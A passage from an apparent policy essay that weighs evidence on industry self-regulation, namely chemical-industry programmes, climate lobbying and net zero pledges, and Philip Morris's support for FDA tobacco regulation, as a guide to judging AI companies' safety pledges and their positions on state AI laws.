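They used conditions at a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey leads a company to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. An early draft found that membership did not reduce pollution, and the published version found that members' plants polluted 15.9 percent more than comparable non-members' plants. The method fails if a company that cleans up one plant applies what it learned there to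 its other plants.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 percent from the same starting point. Both estimates show a reduction, but its size is very uncertain.

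One possible explanation is that an accident at one plant damages every chemical company's reputation, while routine pollution attracts less attention. Whatever the reason, a company's membership could indicate fewer accidents but higher emissions. A single safety score for an AI company could hide a similar difference, for instance between how well it prevents misuse by customers and how well it contains models during tests.

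### Whether outside certification helped

From 2005 the association required its members to be certified by outside auditors and to complete an audit by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

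What the auditors checked may explain these results. They certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not that its emissions were low, according to a 2013 draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. A company could therefore pass with modest goals and high emissions.

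Illinois's SB 315 could have the same weakness, because an AI developer whose own framework permits a dangerous release could make that release and still pass the audit. But the state's fines and published audit reports may put more pressure on companies than the chemical industry's certification did. Chemical companies had also been in the programme for years before certification began, so many may already have made the easiest improvements.

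Andrew King, one of the researchers behind the 2000 study, views outside checks more favourably. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes generally have impartial evaluation and some outside threat to discipline members. The nuclear power industry's programme had both. Its association twice gave its assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An AI company's auditor may need to be backed by a regulator with similar powers, but none of the three state laws lets a regulator stop a model's release because it is dangerous.

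Responsible Care seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation even though it did not reduce members' pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. A joint promise can therefore benefit all its signatories, which gives AI companies a reason to sign one whether or not they intend to change.

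The findings apply much better to voluntary pledges such as the White House Accord than to support for state laws, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for SB 315. Joining Responsible Care was a condition of belonging to a trade association, and it didn't mean a company wanted government regulation. The evidence is a good reason to give AI companies little credit for joining voluntary programmes without penalties.

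### Climate lobbying and emissions

*Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) compared greenhouse gas emissions with federal lobbying at 1,141 firms from 2006 to 2009, when Congress was debating major climate bills. It identified climate lobbying from lobbying reports that mentioned climate change. Firms lobbied on climate in about 14 percent of the yearly observations.

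Firms with higher emissions were more likely to lobby on climate. Among firms that lobbied, the highest and lowest emitters spent more than those in between, after adjusting for company size and sector. High emitters had reason to fight new rules, while low emitters could gain if the rules raised their competitors' costs.

Lobbying spending alone doesn't show a company's position. In 2008 the electricity company Southern Company emitted 165 million tons of greenhouse gas and spent about $14 million on climate lobbying. PG&E, another electricity company, emitted about 4 million tons and spent about $27 million. PG&E supported a cap on carbon emissions and left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 because the Chamber opposed carbon regulation so strongly.

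PG&E fits the U-shape less well than it appears to. Spending was lowest at about 0.8 million tons, and PG&E was above that point, where spending rises with emissions. It was clean for an electricity company, but not among the lowest emitters in the study. Delmas and colleagues also had to infer which side of the policy debate firms were on, and they couldn't count money spent through trade associations. Outsiders studying AI companies face both problems.

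In *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026) tried to solve the first problem. They examined 288,596 federal lobbying reports filed for US-listed companies between 2001 and 2025, about a tenth of which concerned climate. They classified a report as lobbying against climate action if the executives or lobbyists behind it donated mainly to Republicans, and as lobbying for climate action if they donated mainly to Democrats. Donations are a crude guide to any one company's position, but these classifications agreed with reports that stated a position and with two outside sources on companies' climate policies.

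Lobbying positions matched business practices fairly well on this measure. Companies with carbon-intensive businesses spent more on lobbying against climate action, and those developing more green technology spent more on lobbying for it. The pattern also held within the electricity industry, where companies that relied on coal and gas lobbied more against climate action and those that relied heavily on nuclear power lobbied more for it. This is much better evidence than the comparison of five AI companies.

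The method wouldn't work for AI because the parties are less clearly divided on AI safety than on climate, and political groups on both sides of the AI debate have backed or planned to back candidates from both parties.

Leippold and colleagues also offer some evidence that positions add to what outsiders already know. Since 2010, companies that lobbied more against climate action have had higher stock returns, and the usual measures of carbon risk did not explain the difference. The researchers think investors demand a higher return because such lobbying reveals that new climate rules would hurt a company more than its published emissions suggest. Consistent with this, share prices fell when companies disclosed the lobbying.

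An AI company's opposition to a safety law might likewise reveal that compliance would cost it more than its published documents suggest. That would help investors estimate the law's effect on profits, but it would show how careful the company is only if the cost came from adding safeguards the company lacks.

### Climate pledges

Many companies promise to reach net zero emissions, usually by 2050, but do little to support the laws that would help them get there. InfluenceMap, a London think tank, assessed 293 large companies in 2023. It found that 58 percent of those with a net zero or similar target were at risk of "net zero greenwash" because of their lobbying, Trellis reported.

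That figure overstates how many companies were fighting climate laws. According to DeSmog's *More than Half of World's Largest Companies' Net Zero Pledges Are False* (2023), a company with a target counted as at risk if it wasn't supportive enough of the policies needed to meet the Paris Agreement. SDG Action's *Net-zero saboteurs* gives a narrower figure: nearly a quarter of companies with net zero commitments had directly lobbied governments to weaken or delay climate policies. An even larger share stayed out of policy debates while industry associations lobbied on their behalf, mostly against climate policies. Google's and Meta's recent records on state AI laws look similar.

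About 58 percent of S&P 500 companies with targets for their direct emissions reported flat or rising emissions since 2021, according to *Emission Impossible* (2026) from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. (The match with InfluenceMap's percentage is a coincidence.) The figure doesn't show whether the targets had any effect, because emissions might have been higher without them.

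*Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) matched companies that adopted a long-term net zero target with similar companies that hadn't, and compared how each group's emissions changed. In its sample of 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries, the number with such targets rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. The broadest emissions data covered about 1,600 companies from 2015 to 2023.

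Companies showed little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts after adopting a climate target. Most estimates pointed to slightly lower emissions, but they were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Some of the more demanding management practices improved, often starting shortly before the company announced its target. Companies with stronger climate management were also more likely to adopt a target. This resembles the explanation that AI companies endorse what they already do. A climate pledge gives some indication of a company's existing management but doesn't reliably predict a quick change in its emissions.

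A net zero target is fairly similar to an AI company's promise to pause if its models become too dangerous. Both require little spending at first and expensive action later. But a company can put off most of the work on a 2050 target for years, while AI companies approached their thresholds much sooner. Within about two years of the Seoul summit, four of them had weakened their pledges to pause.

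None of these climate studies tests whether companies that lobby for climate laws later cut their emissions more than companies that oppose such laws. The lobbying studies compare companies' positions with their businesses, and the studies of later emissions cover pledges. The claim that a policy position predicts later conduct remains largely untested, even with emissions data on more than a thousand companies.

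### Philip Morris and the FDA

In the 1990s, Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, joined other cigarette manufacturers in suing to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency lacked the authority to do so, Philip Morris began to support a bill to give the FDA that authority. The company sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States at the time. Its main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, which critics nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". President Obama signed the bill in June 2009.

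In a 2005 paper in the journal Tobacco Control, Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone examined internal Philip Morris documents that lawsuits had made public. They found that the company supported regulation as part of a wider effort to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. Philip Morris also hoped that regulation would make it look responsible and help it in court.

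The law gave Philip Morris several possible advantages over its competitors. It restricted advertising, which smaller brands needed more than Marlboro did, and required FDA review of new products. It also banned most flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, which the large American manufacturers sold. The ban covered clove cigarettes, which were mostly imported from Indonesia, and the World Trade Organization later ruled that it discriminated against them.

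The larger competitors fared better than the law's nickname implied. In 2013, Lorillard, which had fought the law, received the FDA's first clearances for new cigarettes under one of the agency's main review routes. Philip Morris still had about half of the market several years after the law passed. The law may have protected that share, but Philip Morris's Marlboro brand was already dominant, so the share might have held up anyway.

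Philip Morris's support for the law was a poor guide to its past conduct. In 2006 a federal judge found that it had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades, as had Reynolds and Lorillard, which both opposed FDA regulation. Philip Morris also challenged the FDA after the law passed, joining the same two competitors in a 2015 lawsuit over the agency's guidance on changes to product labels.

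This example covers one company and one law, so it can't show how often support for regulation is self-interested. Cigarettes also kill people who use them as intended, which limits how safe any manufacturer's practices can be. AI developers can differ more in safety, because testing and security can change how much harm a model does. A self-interested company's support didn't make the tobacco law worthless, and public health groups also backed it.

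Philip Morris's internal documents are the most useful parallel because they revealed what the company hoped to gain, which its public statements and lobbying could not have shown. The documents became available only because people sued. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce similar records, including what the company's staff expected from the laws it opposed and later supported.
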